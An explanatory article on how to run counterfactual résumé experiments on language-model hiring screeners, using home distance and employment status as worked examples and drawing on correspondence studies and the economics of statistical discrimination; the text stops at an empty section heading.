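# Counterfactual résumé experiments on language models: varying home distance and employment status

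## Testing a résumé screener by changing one fact

A counterfactual résumé experiment tests how changing one fact about an applicant affects a hiring tool's output. A researcher copies an application, changes that fact in the copy and submits both versions. Suppose a dental clinic wants a receptionist, and the applicant has four years of front-desk work and a certificate in medical billing. She lives 2 miles from the clinic in one version and 25 miles away in the other, and everything else is identical. If the near version scores 81 out of 100 and the far version scores 74, either the distance lowered her score by seven points or the tool's scores vary by that much even when the application doesn't change.

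A screening model is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that someone has asked to score, choose between or rank job applicants. The original application is the base résumé, and the two versions made from it are a résumé pair. The fact that differs between them is the attribute, and its values, such as 2 miles and 25 miles for home distance, are its levels. Because one pair provides very little evidence, researchers run the comparison over many base résumés. The average change in the output is the effect of the attribute.

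Most published experiments of this kind change the applicant's name to suggest a race or sex. The same procedure works for home distance and employment status (whether the applicant has worked recently), but the results are much harder to interpret. The models tested are often the same ones organisations use. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models without adapting them to the task.

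### What the model receives and what it returns

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt, the text given to the screening model. The prompt begins with an instruction that the model is an assistant screening applicants for recruiters, followed by the job description, the CV and a list of questions. Seven of the questions ask the model to pick a level on a short scale, such as whether the CV shows none, half or all of the required skills. A formula outside the model combines the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Required skills have a weight of 30, relevant experience 25, seniority 15, and four lesser criteria share the remaining 30. The researchers then rank the CVs for each job by score and treat the top five as the shortlist.

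In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use a much simpler prompt. The model plays a hiring manager, receives a candidate profile along with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, and must answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

The choice of prompt matters a lot for an attribute like distance. None of the seven scored questions in the first prompt concerns where the applicant lives. A model that stuck to the rubric would give both versions of the receptionist's résumé the same score, and a consistent gap would mean that the address had influenced judgments about skills or experience. The yes-or-no prompt sets no criteria, so a penalty for distance there might reflect an assumption about punctuality. A researcher who finds no effect with the rubric has therefore learned little about how the same model would respond to the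 yes-or-no prompt.

Whether a test detects the effect of a changed fact also depends on the form of answer the model is asked to give. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six forms: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. They added or deleted qualifications and checked which forms of answer changed. Among the judgments of a single résumé, the 0–100 score was the most sensitive and the shortlist-or-reject decision the least. In one case, they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time, so a test that recorded only decisions would have missed the effect.

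Home distance presumably affects the model less than three missing qualifications do. It may change a score by a few points but seldom produce a flip, where the model accepts one version of a résumé and rejects the other. An experiment that records only yes or no can therefore miss the effect.

### What "counterfactual" means

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some fact been different. The researcher's question about the receptionist has this form: would the model have rated the same woman differently if she had lived further away? Statisticians write the two possibilities as two potential outcomes. If Y(2) is her score at 2 miles and Y(25) her score at 25 miles, the effect of the distance on her score is

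Y(25) − Y(2).

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) describes what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference: each individual either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same individual. An employer who has read an application from someone living 25 miles away cannot read it afresh as if the applicant lived 2 miles away. Randomised experiments compare groups instead, which gives an average effect but not the effect on any one person.

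A language model is a more convenient subject. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines a counterfactual prediction as the output a trained model would have produced from the altered text, and a researcher can observe this output by running the model on that text. If the researcher sends the two versions as separate requests, the model reads the second with no memory of the first.

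This convenience has a limit, because many models give different answers to the same question. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times each with two OpenAI models. The standard deviation of a CV's score across the runs averaged 4.11 points for GPT-6 Luna and 1.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times larger, or roughly 5.8 and 2.0 points. The receptionist's seven-point loss would therefore be unremarkable on Luna but quite hard to attribute to chance on Sol. To measure this variation, a careful experiment includes null pairs, in which the researcher submits the same résumé twice and records how much the output changes.

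The counterfactual changes only a line on the résumé. A real woman who lived 25 miles away might have had different jobs and schools. The experiment deliberately holds these fixed, so its result measures only the effect of changing that line.

### From employers to models

The method is several decades older than language models. Economists and sociologists developed it to detect discrimination by employers, and called it the correspondence study. The researcher sends invented résumés to employers with real vacancies and counts the callbacks, which are positive replies, usually invitations to interview. British researchers were running such tests on the treatment of minorities by 1970. A rival method, the audit study, sent pairs of actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two people match in every respect an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and could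 adjust their behavior to suit it. Correspondence studies avoid both problems because their applicants exist only on paper.

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. They adapted real job seekers' résumés, using Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston so that nobody would recognise them. They chose names from Massachusetts birth records that were much more common among White or among African-American babies, then dropped those that people in a street survey failed to link to either race. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly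 assigned a White-sounding name to one résumé and an African-American-sounding name to the other.

The researchers sent nearly 5,000 résumés. Those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points, or 50%. An applicant named Emily would need to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, compared with about 15 for an applicant named Lakisha. The researchers estimated that having a White name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight extra years of experience.

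Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer four different résumés, because sending the same one twice under two names would probably have aroused suspicion. Their study therefore has no pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The 3.20-point gap is a difference between average callback rates, and the comparison is fair because they assigned the names at random. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant received a callback. The gap comes entirely from the 8.4% of cases in which employers favoured the White applicants and the 3.5% in which they favoured the African-American applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that callbacks are a crude measure, since they don't show who was hired or at what wage.

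When a model does the screening, several of these difficulties go away, because the same model can screen both versions of a résumé thousands of times. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, were among the first to apply the method to language models. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, made eight versions of each with different names and pronouns, and asked models that are now several generations old for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Later experiments have been larger. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes one with about 361,000 invented résumés, and Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to each of fourteen models.

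The test costs little to run. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, 1,000 calls cost $0.79 with GPT-6 Luna and $9.65 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so 10,000 pairs, at two calls per pair, would cost about $16 or $193. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that companies retrain their matching software too often for hand-made studies to keep up, which makes a cheap, repeatable test almost a necessity.

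Repeating the test matters because results do not carry over from employers to models, or from one model to another. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, much as human employers had. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. Employers' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how most of these models treat names, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better guide to how they treat distance or unemployment.

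These experiments are convenient, but no job is at stake in them. The employers in Boston and Chicago believed they were choosing someone to interview, and their replies were part of actual hiring. A model in an experiment only answers a researcher's prompt. Ul Haq and colleagues say that they measured how models responded to edited CVs, not hiring outcomes. A deployed system has its own instructions and cut-off, and a recruiter may or may not read its results. For this reason, Roy and colleagues argue that the whole configured system should be tested. Such systems do affect real applicants. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reported that Workday, a maker of personnel software, must answer claims that its AI tools weeded out job applicants at other companies.

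### Why distance and employment status are harder cases than names

Nearly everyone agrees that changing only the first name on a résumé should not change its score, because a name has no bearing on how well someone runs a front desk. Any effect beyond the noise therefore counts against the model. Yashwant and colleagues link the résumé pair to counterfactual fairness, a criterion from computer science under which a decision must stay the same when only a protected attribute such as race changes. The main worry about names is that they might suggest something besides race. To check whether employers were reacting to social class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship.

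There is no such agreement about distance. *Do Low-Wage Employers Discriminate against Applicants with Long Commutes?* (Phillips, 2020) reports a correspondence study of this attribute in Washington, DC, and suggests some respectable motives for employers to prefer applicants who live nearby. A long commute may itself leave a worker tired or late, and earlier research that Phillips cites found that absences rose when a firm moved further from an employee's home. An employer might also use distance to guess how good a worker is, on the theory that good workers find jobs near home and only weaker ones have to look further away.

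An address also carries information about the neighbourhood. Bertrand and Mullainathan had assigned addresses at random too, and found that applicants from wealthier, better-educated or Whiter areas got more callbacks. But as Phillips points out, they did not control for distance, and poor neighbourhoods are often far from the jobs, so their result mixes the effects of neighbourhood and distance. If a model gave the receptionist a lower score at 25 miles, the cause might be the distance or her neighbourhood, and the score alone would not show which.

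Researchers disagree about whether to treat home distance as a protected characteristic or as a relevant factor in hiring. Yashwant and colleagues list place of residence with sex, age, language and disability among the protected characteristics that their test varies. A clinic could reasonably consider distance when hiring a receptionist who has to unlock the door at seven in the morning, but distance would be irrelevant to a job done entirely from home.

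Employment status raises the same problem. Someone out of work for a year may have lost touch with the software or rules of the trade, or she may have been ill, raising a child, or unlucky with her last employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted employment gaps as a weakness when they sorted résumés by quality. They were probably right about how employers would see a gap, but it is unclear whether employers would be right. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as candidates without one, and with its opposite. All ten leaned towards the first statement. The researchers knew of no published study that had directly established whether it is true of people once hired, and they declined to call the models' preference a bias.

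## Building a pair of résumés that differs in one attribute

To build a résumé pair, a researcher chooses a job and a base résumé, picks the two values of the attribute to compare, writes the edit, holds everything else constant, checks the result and submits the two versions in separate conversations. Changing one fact without changing others is difficult. With employment dates it is strictly impossible, so the researcher has to decide which second fact to let change.

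From here on, the example job is dispatcher at a heating-repair company. The dispatcher takes calls from customers, decides which technician goes where, and works in the company's office from 7 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., so distance from home could plausibly matter. The advertisement requires two years of dispatch experience and lists scheduling software and some Spanish as desirable.

### Choosing the base résumé

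The base résumé should be good but not outstanding. If the applicant is so strong that the model gives her nearly full marks at either distance, the two scores can hardly differ, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), every invented applicant therefore has less experience than the job requires, lacks one secondary skill and comes from a related but different industry.

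A base résumé with only moderate weaknesses may still be shortlisted every time. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that met every mandatory requirement and 80–90% of the desirable ones. Most of the nine models they tested shortlisted every version, so those models' yes-or-no decisions showed no differences between versions. A researcher can catch this problem early by scoring the base résumés before writing any variants. Our dispatcher has five years of experience and knows the software but speaks no Spanish.

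One base résumé is never enough, because a model might react to distance only for certain kinds of applicants. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of résumés for each of 6,006 job postings. The résumés in each pair differed only in the name, and their schools and former employers came from databases that matched the posting's area and industry. Yashwant and colleagues also include applicants who don't fit the job. A test with only qualified applicants can show that an edit lowers the ranking of good applicants, but not that it raises the ranking of unsuitable ones.

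### The lines that change

The researcher should fix the levels before seeing any scores, because the choice can decide the result. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, sent invented applications for office jobs to American employers. Callback rates did not differ among applicants who had been out of work for 24 weeks or less, but the rate fell from 11.6% at 24 weeks to 9.1% at 52. If they had compared only 4 weeks with 24, they would have concluded that unemployment made no difference.

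For the dispatcher, the levels are 2 and 25 miles for home distance, and in work now or out of work for twelve months for employment status. Only these lines change:

| Attribute | Level | Line in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Home distance | 2 miles | Distance from home to workplace: 2 miles |
| Home distance | 25 miles | Distance from home to workplace: 25 miles |
| Employment status | In work now | Dispatcher, Harlow Heating, December 2021 – present |
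| Employment status | Out of work for twelve months | Dispatcher, Harlow Heating, December 2020 – December 2025 |

The prompt gives the application date as 1 December 2026. Without that date, a model whose training data ended in 2025 might treat a job that ended in December 2025 as current.

The job description under the employment line also needs care, because people usually describe a current job in the present tense ("assign technicians") and a former one in the past tense ("assigned technicians"). Changing the employment status would therefore mean changing every verb to look natural. The dispatcher's résumé has no verbs: "Daily schedule for 14 technicians; about 60 customer calls a day."

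### Keeping the wording and layout fixed

Verb tenses may matter even when the facts are the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much presentation matters when the evidence of competence stays constant. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, an American database of jobs and the skills they require, and invented six applicants for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They then wrote each of the 102 applicants' résumés in five forms. One was an ordinary bulleted résumé. The others added redundant summary language, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing assistant would, or imitated the jumbled text left by software that extracts text from a document.

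An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill, and 505 of the 510 passed. Six small open models then scored each résumé alone, and the researchers compared the scores of applicants for the same job. Over 1,000 such comparisons, switching both applicants' résumés from the ordinary form to one of the others changed the result between 28.5% and 45.6% of the time, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B scored the stronger applicant higher most often, in 78.1% of cases, but 29.6% of its comparisons still changed.

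For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and Xiao break the figure down by type of change. The extraction errors altered 47.2% of comparisons, the AI polish 40.4%, the paragraphs 38.0% and the redundant language 25.2%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for current systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are very small by today's standards. In a fifth of the possible pairings, the two applicants are of the same standard, so a one-point shift can change the result. Chen and Xiao also don't report scoring identical text twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But even a much smaller sensitivity would matter for an attribute like distance, whose effect may be only a few points.

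Suppose a researcher asks a language model to "rewrite this résumé for someone who lives 25 miles away" and leaves the near version unchanged. Every far version is now more polished than its partner, so the average difference in scores combines the effects of distance and polish. Adding more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. If rewriting raised scores by four points and distance lowered them by four, the measured effect would be zero. Yashwant and colleagues warn of a similar problem with model-written variants, so they finish the base résumé before making any edits.

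The simplest safeguard is to replace the line by hand or with a short program, then compare the two files automatically to confirm that nothing else differs. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao kept all the text before the edited section identical to the byte. They also wrote two texts for each condition, to avoid mistaking the effect of one phrase for the effect of the attribute. For the dispatcher, a second wording of the distance line might be "Commute: 25 miles each way".

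### When one fact cannot change alone

Changing one line of a résumé can change several facts about the candidate. The obvious way to make the dispatcher unemployed is to change the end date of her job from "present" to "December 2025", but this also cuts her experience from five years to four. If her score falls, the model may be responding to the missing year of experience rather than to her unemployment.

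The problem is one of arithmetic. For someone whose only break from work is the current one,

time since starting work = experience + time out of work.

Career length equals years of experience plus years out of work, so changing one of the three changes at least one other. The original dispatcher has 5 = 5 + 0. Moving only the end date gives 5 = 4 + 1. The version in the table also moves the start date back, giving 6 = 5 + 1, so she keeps five years of experience but her career began a year earlier. That seems the smaller problem for this job, because the résumé gives no age or graduation date and a slightly earlier start has little bearing on how well she can dispatch technicians. A researcher could also start from a résumé with a twelve-month break early in the career and move the break to the end. Experience and career length would then stay the same, and the versions would differ in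 when the break occurred.

Running more than one construction is useful. If the dispatcher lost 8 points for being out of work when the start date was moved and 10 when it wasn't, about 2 of the 10 would come from the shorter experience and later start, and 8 from the rest of the edit.

Experience might also affect how much a gap counts. In a simple model by Farber and colleagues, an employer estimates an applicant's quality from several imperfect signals, each with a precision *h* (the inverse of its variance). The weight on signal *m* is

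*h*ₘ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₖ).

If all the signals are equally precise, a gap gets a quarter of the weight when it is one of four signals and an eighth when it is one of eight, so a long work history should make a gap less damaging. Their experiment gave this prediction little support, since the effect of unemployment hardly varied with the applicant's age. The prediction is still another reason not to let experience vary by accident.

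Distance presents a different difficulty because few applicants write on a résumé how far away they live, and a line that does so invites the reader to consider it. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found a similar effect when they asked a model to play a shopper deciding whether to buy Coca-Cola at various prices. When they added the price of a competing product to the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often ignore the competing price.

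Both versions of the dispatcher's application state a distance, so the presence of that line cannot explain a difference in the model's responses. But stating the distance draws attention to it, which may make the difference between 2 and 25 miles matter more than it would if the model had to work it out from an address. The result therefore applies to systems that receive the distance as a figure, perhaps from an application form. Using addresses instead would be more natural, but the two applications would then also differ in neighbourhood.

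A résumé that doesn't mention distance is not a neutral baseline for the 25-mile version. A model may score an applicant who gives no distance as if she lived nearby, or it may mark her down for an incomplete form. Suppose the average scores are 82 at 2 miles and 78 at 25 miles. If the résumé without a distance scores 82, comparing it with the 25-mile version would show a four-point penalty. If it scores 78, the same comparison would show no penalty, even though the gap between 2 and 25 miles is four points in both cases.

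Chen and Xiao's *Beyond the Name* shows how leaving a section out of one résumé in a pair can mislead researchers. Their résumés ended with a section of additional information that either hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or was neutral. They paired each of these résumés with a version that lacked the section, and forced the models to choose. The models chose the résumé with the neutral section 64.8% of the time, and those with ethnic or cultural hints between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. Apparently the models preferred a fuller résumé, whatever the extra section contained. A researcher who had compared only one minority group's résumés with the shorter version might have reported a preference for that group.

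### Checking what the model inferred

An edit can't work as intended if the model misses it, so researchers run a manipulation check. They give the model the edited application and ask about the attribute instead of asking for a score. They do this in a separate conversation because a question about distance would draw the model's attention to it before the scoring.

Gaebler and colleagues needed such a check because they edited real applications for teaching jobs, which were full of clues about the applicants. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges, and mentions of a spouse, parenthood or ethnic background. They also removed the locations of jobs held during college, which might have contradicted the new college they inserted. They chose this college at random from three large Texas universities, regardless of the assigned race and sex. To choose names, they trained a statistical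 model on a sample of North Carolina voters and kept the twenty names that most strongly indicated each combination of race and sex.

They then asked the screening models for each applicant's race and gender. For most models, the answers matched the intended race and gender in more than 90% of cases. The exceptions were mainly weaker models that refused to answer or produced nonsense. When these models did name a race and gender, their answers closely matched the intended ones.

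Because the check passed, a difference in ratings was evidence about the effect of perceived race and sex. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the study, that the models rated women and non-White applicants slightly higher. They suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training caused this, but did not test the idea. *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* reports that the differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. Four rewordings of the prompt, tested on GPT-3.5, changed the estimates only modestly.

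The same supplement reveals a weakness in this check. Gaebler and colleagues trained another statistical model to guess the applicants' real race and gender from the text, and it did about as well after the redaction as before. Some edited applications must therefore have had a man's name above text that still resembled a woman's. When asked directly, the models reported the race and gender that the name implied, but the conflicting text could have weakened the name's effect on the ratings. Likewise, the résumé of a dispatcher who supposedly lives 25 miles away should not list a local phone number or volunteer work at the library next door to the office.

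A check is most informative when the clue is faint. In *Beyond the Name*, all the models identified the intended background from explicit hints, but their success rates with the subtlest hints ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. If a researcher gave the dispatcher an address instead of a distance and found no effect, the model might have ignored the distance or failed to work it out. Asking the model how far she lives from the office would help show which. But a correct answer would not prove that the model used the distance when scoring. Chen and Xiao's models identified the background in 75.7% of cases overall, yet any common effect of minority background on their scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

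The researcher should also ask about facts that were supposed to stay the same. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call such questions placebo tests in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They told 3,080 Americans about an imaginary country developing nuclear weapons, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy. They then asked about ten other features, such as the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The groups' beliefs differed on all ten. People who had read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that traded more with the United States, and any of these beliefs might have affected their views on attacking it.

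Language models fill in missing facts in the same way. When Gui and Toubia raised a product's price in their prompts, GPT-4o mini also assumed higher prices for the last purchase and for the competing product. For the dispatcher, useful placebo questions would be about her age, her years of experience and the income of her neighbourhood. If the model's answers differ between the near and far versions, the edit has changed what the model assumes about her beyond the distance.

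A company that wants to know how the distance line affects applicants' scores can count everything the model infers from the line as part of the effect. But a researcher who wants to know whether the commute itself lowers the score must somehow block the other inferences. Stating more facts in the prompt only partly blocks them. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's trade and alliances, beliefs about those features and closely related ones moved closer together, but beliefs about wealth and religion still differed widely.

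Dafoe and colleagues got the best results from a story in which chance decided the attribute. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, and the country stayed democratic or became a dictatorship depending on whether the president survived. The dispatcher's application could similarly say that the company has two offices and assigns new dispatchers by lottery, and that this applicant has drawn the one 2 miles, or 25 miles, from her home. Her address is then the same in both versions, and the distance carries no information about her. However, this makes the application rather odd, and a lottery may not block every inference. One that they used in a study of subsidised childcare reduced the unwanted differences in belief without eliminating them.

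Another remedy, which Gui and Toubia recommend, is to tell the model that the researcher set the price at random. This made their simulated shoppers more realistic. It would be a poor way to test a screening model, because an employer's prompt contains no such statement and the model might respond differently to a hiring task described as an experiment.

### Submitting the versions

The model should receive each version in a new conversation. Showing it both at once would reveal the one difference and make it seem important. It could also produce an order effect, where the position of a résumé in the prompt changes the choice. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés in *Beyond the Name*, the models overwhelmingly picked the first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases.

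The job description, instructions, model version and model settings must also be the same for both résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes an experiment on names that held all of these constant and still ran each version twice. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which in theory makes the output repeatable. But the software that runs a model can introduce small variations, and null pairs measure how large they are.

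### Crossing distance with employment status

With two attributes of two levels each, every base résumé yields four versions. Suppose a researcher makes them for many dispatchers and obtains these invented average scores:

| | In work now | Out of work for twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 82 | 77 |
| 25 miles | 78 | 67 |

For employed applicants, increasing the home distance from 2 to 25 miles changes the score by 78 − 82 = −4 points. For unemployed applicants, the change is 67 − 77 = −10. The main effect of distance is the average of the two, −7. Similarly, being unemployed lowers the score by 5 points at 2 miles and 11 at 25 miles, so the main effect of employment status is −8.

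The interaction measures how much the effect of one attribute depends on the other:

(67 − 77) − (78 − 82) = −10 − (−4) = −6.

If the two penalties added up, an applicant who lived far away and was unemployed would score 82 − 4 − 5 = 73. She scores 67, six points lower. A model might produce this pattern if it treated a long commute as a minor inconvenience for someone with a job but as a sign of desperation in someone without one. A researcher who tested distance only on employed applicants would find a loss of 4 points and miss the 10-point loss among unemployed applicants.

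Statistical software can cause confusion here. If the researcher codes distance as *F* = 1 for far and 0 for near, and employment as *U* = 1 for out of work and 0 for in work, the four averages correspond to

score = 82 − 4*F* − 5*U* − 6*FU*.

The coefficient on *F* is −4, which is the effect of distance for employed applicants. The main effect of distance is −7. Coding the levels as −½ and +½ makes the coefficients equal the main effects.

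Interactions are also harder to measure. If the four averages are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many runs. An experiment just large enough to detect a 7-point effect of distance could easily miss a 6-point interaction.

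## What it means to call the difference a bias

Suppose a researcher tests several hundred base résumés for the dispatcher's job. The 25-mile versions score seven points lower on average than the 2-mile versions, while null pairs hardly differ. Calling the model biased against applicants who live far away could mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
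|---|---|
| The score shifts systematically with distance | Many résumé pairs, with null pairs for comparison |
| The shift misestimates job performance | Records of how nearby and distant employees performed |
| The shift comes from group averages | Evidence of what the score depends on besides the applicant's own record |
| The shift is unfair | The relevant facts and a moral argument |

Résumé pairs establish only that the score shifts. Testing ten thousand more pairs would give the size of the shift to a tenth of a point, but would not help establish the other three claims.

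A systematic shift in one direction is a statistical bias, whether or not it is justifiable. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" in this descriptive sense and adds that whether a factor is inappropriate depends on the context. For example, the paper reports that the model QwQ-32B recommended interviews 4 percentage points more often when a résumé showed better Spanish. That would be reasonable at the heating company, whose advertisement lists Spanish as desirable, but hard to defend for a job in which nobody speaks it.

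Researchers often go from measuring a difference to calling it discrimination. Gao and colleagues, for example, title a chart of callback gaps between White and Black names "Race Discrimination". This does little harm with names, since hardly anyone thinks a name affects the work. Castleman and colleagues rely on the same agreement when they show models two equally qualified candidates with different demographic hints and count any choice between them as an error. Most of the models they tested erred more than 10% of the time. Researchers can't count errors this way for home distance, because an applicant who lives 2 miles away and one who lives 25 miles away may not be equally good for the job. Checking whether they are would require records of how people performed once hired, which these experiments lack.

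Even a shift of zero can be an error. If distant dispatchers really did perform worse, a model that ignored distance would overrate them.

### How group averages enter an estimate

Statistical discrimination occurs when an employer knows too little about a person and judges them by what the employer believes is the average for their group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to papers by the economists Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), who both explained unequal treatment without assuming that employers disliked any group.

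In Phelps's version, the employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only a signal of it, such as a test score or a résumé. The signal equals the true skill plus a random error. If skill and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of the skill is

estimate = *w* × individual signal + (1 − *w*) × group mean,

where the weight is

*w* = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of error).

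If the signal contains no error, *w* is 1 and the group mean does not affect the estimate. If the signal is mostly error, *w* is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the group mean whatever the résumé contains. Aigner and Cain (1977) point out in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that test designers call *w* reliability, the squared correlation between a test score and true skill.

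Suppose two dispatchers apply for a job, each with a signal of 70, and the employer believes that nearby applicants average 60 and distant ones 50. If the weight on the signal, *w*, is 0.6, the nearby applicant's estimate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, and the distant applicant's is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. If *w* is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. The gap equals (1 − *w*) times the difference between the group means, so it falls from 4 points to 1 as the signal becomes more reliable.

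Phelps also considered groups with equal averages whose signals differ in reliability. Suppose employed and unemployed dispatchers both average 60, but the employer weights the résumés of employed applicants at 0.9 and those of unemployed applicants, whose last job may be out of date, at 0.6. A signal of 70 produces estimates of 69 for an employed applicant and 66 for an unemployed one, while a signal of 50 produces 51 and 54. Unemployment lowers the strong applicant's estimate by 3 points and raises the weak applicant's by the same amount, so an experiment that averaged over both might show no effect.

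Every judgment of a résumé relies on group averages, so every such judgment would be biased if any use of averages were a bias. The dispatcher's five years of experience count in her favour only because people with five years' experience tend to do the job better than people with none. Aigner and Cain raise the same problem for the view that employers should judge an applicant on her own characteristics and not those of her group. They ask whether a test score is an "own" characteristic or refers to the group of people with that score. Anyone who objects to a particular group average therefore has to explain what is wrong with using it.

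In Arrow's version, the groups start out identical, but employers believe that one is less skilled and reward its members less for learning a skill, so fewer of them learn it and the belief comes true. Unemployment could work similarly. If screening models reject people who have been out of work for a year, those people stay out of work longer and their skills may fade. Low scores would then be accurate partly because earlier low scores had kept these people out of work.

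### When the beliefs are wrong

The worked example took the employer's beliefs as given. Suppose the true averages are 60 for nearby applicants and 58 for distant ones, a difference of 2 instead of 10. At *w* = 0.6, an employer who knew this would estimate 66 and 65.2, a gap of 0.8 points. An employer who believes that distant applicants average 50 still estimates a gap of 4 points, and 3.2 of those come from the false belief. The error shrinks when the résumé is more reliable: at *w* = 0.9, the gap is 1 point when it should be 0.2.

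Economists have paid little attention to whether the beliefs behind discrimination are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half of the papers tested whether dislike or beliefs explained the unequal treatment, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were correct.

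Aigner and Cain argued that such mistakes should not last, because firms that misjudge workers lose business to firms that judge them better. They allowed one exception, when all employers make the same error. Language models make that exception much more plausible, because thousands of employers could screen with the same model and none of them would learn how well the rejected applicants would have done.

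The economist William Spriggs objects to the concept of statistical discrimination. According to the news site Quartz, he considers it an example of how racism enters economic theory, because it treats bigoted beliefs as the product of observing real differences between groups. Broadening the concept to include inaccurate beliefs answers part of this objection, because an employer can rely on a group average without ever having observed it, and that average may be false.

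### Dislike can produce the same decisions

In the economist Gary Becker's 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with members of some group and so demands more of them, even if he knows they are as skilled as other applicants.

Résumés alone cannot distinguish this employer from one with low expectations. Suppose Anna interviews anyone whose estimated skill is at least 64. She believes that nearby applicants average 60 and distant ones 50, and she uses *w* = 0.6. A nearby applicant then needs a signal of about 66.7 to get an interview, and a distant one needs about 73.3. Ben believes that both groups average 60 but dislikes hiring people from far away, so he requires an estimate of 64 from nearby applicants and 68 from distant ones. His signal cut-offs are also about 66.7 and 73.3, so he and Anna will make the same decision about every résumé. Bohren and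 colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, dislike alone or beliefs alone can produce any given pattern of discrimination.

Knowing the groups' true performance doesn't solve the problem either. In the example where the true averages differ by 2 points, accurate beliefs would explain only 0.8 points of the 4-point gap. A researcher who assumed employers' beliefs were accurate would attribute the other 3.2 points to dislike, when they came from employers' mistaken beliefs.

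Bohren and colleagues demonstrated this error experimentally. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then showed profiles of these workers to 577 other people who acted as employers. The profiles gave nationality, age and gender along with trivia such as a favourite film, but no test results. The employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked the employers to guess each group's average, they mistakenly expected the Americans to have done much worse. After learning the true averages, they changed their later offers in the direction those averages implied. Someone following the usual reasoning would have concluded from the initial offers that the employers disliked Americans.

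A researcher could try the same thing on a screening model by stating in the prompt that the company's distant dispatchers have performed as well as its nearby ones. If the seven-point penalty disappeared, the most likely explanation would be that the model had assumed distant dispatchers perform worse. But the penalty could also disappear because the model treated the sentence as an instruction to ignore distance.

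### The JobFair test

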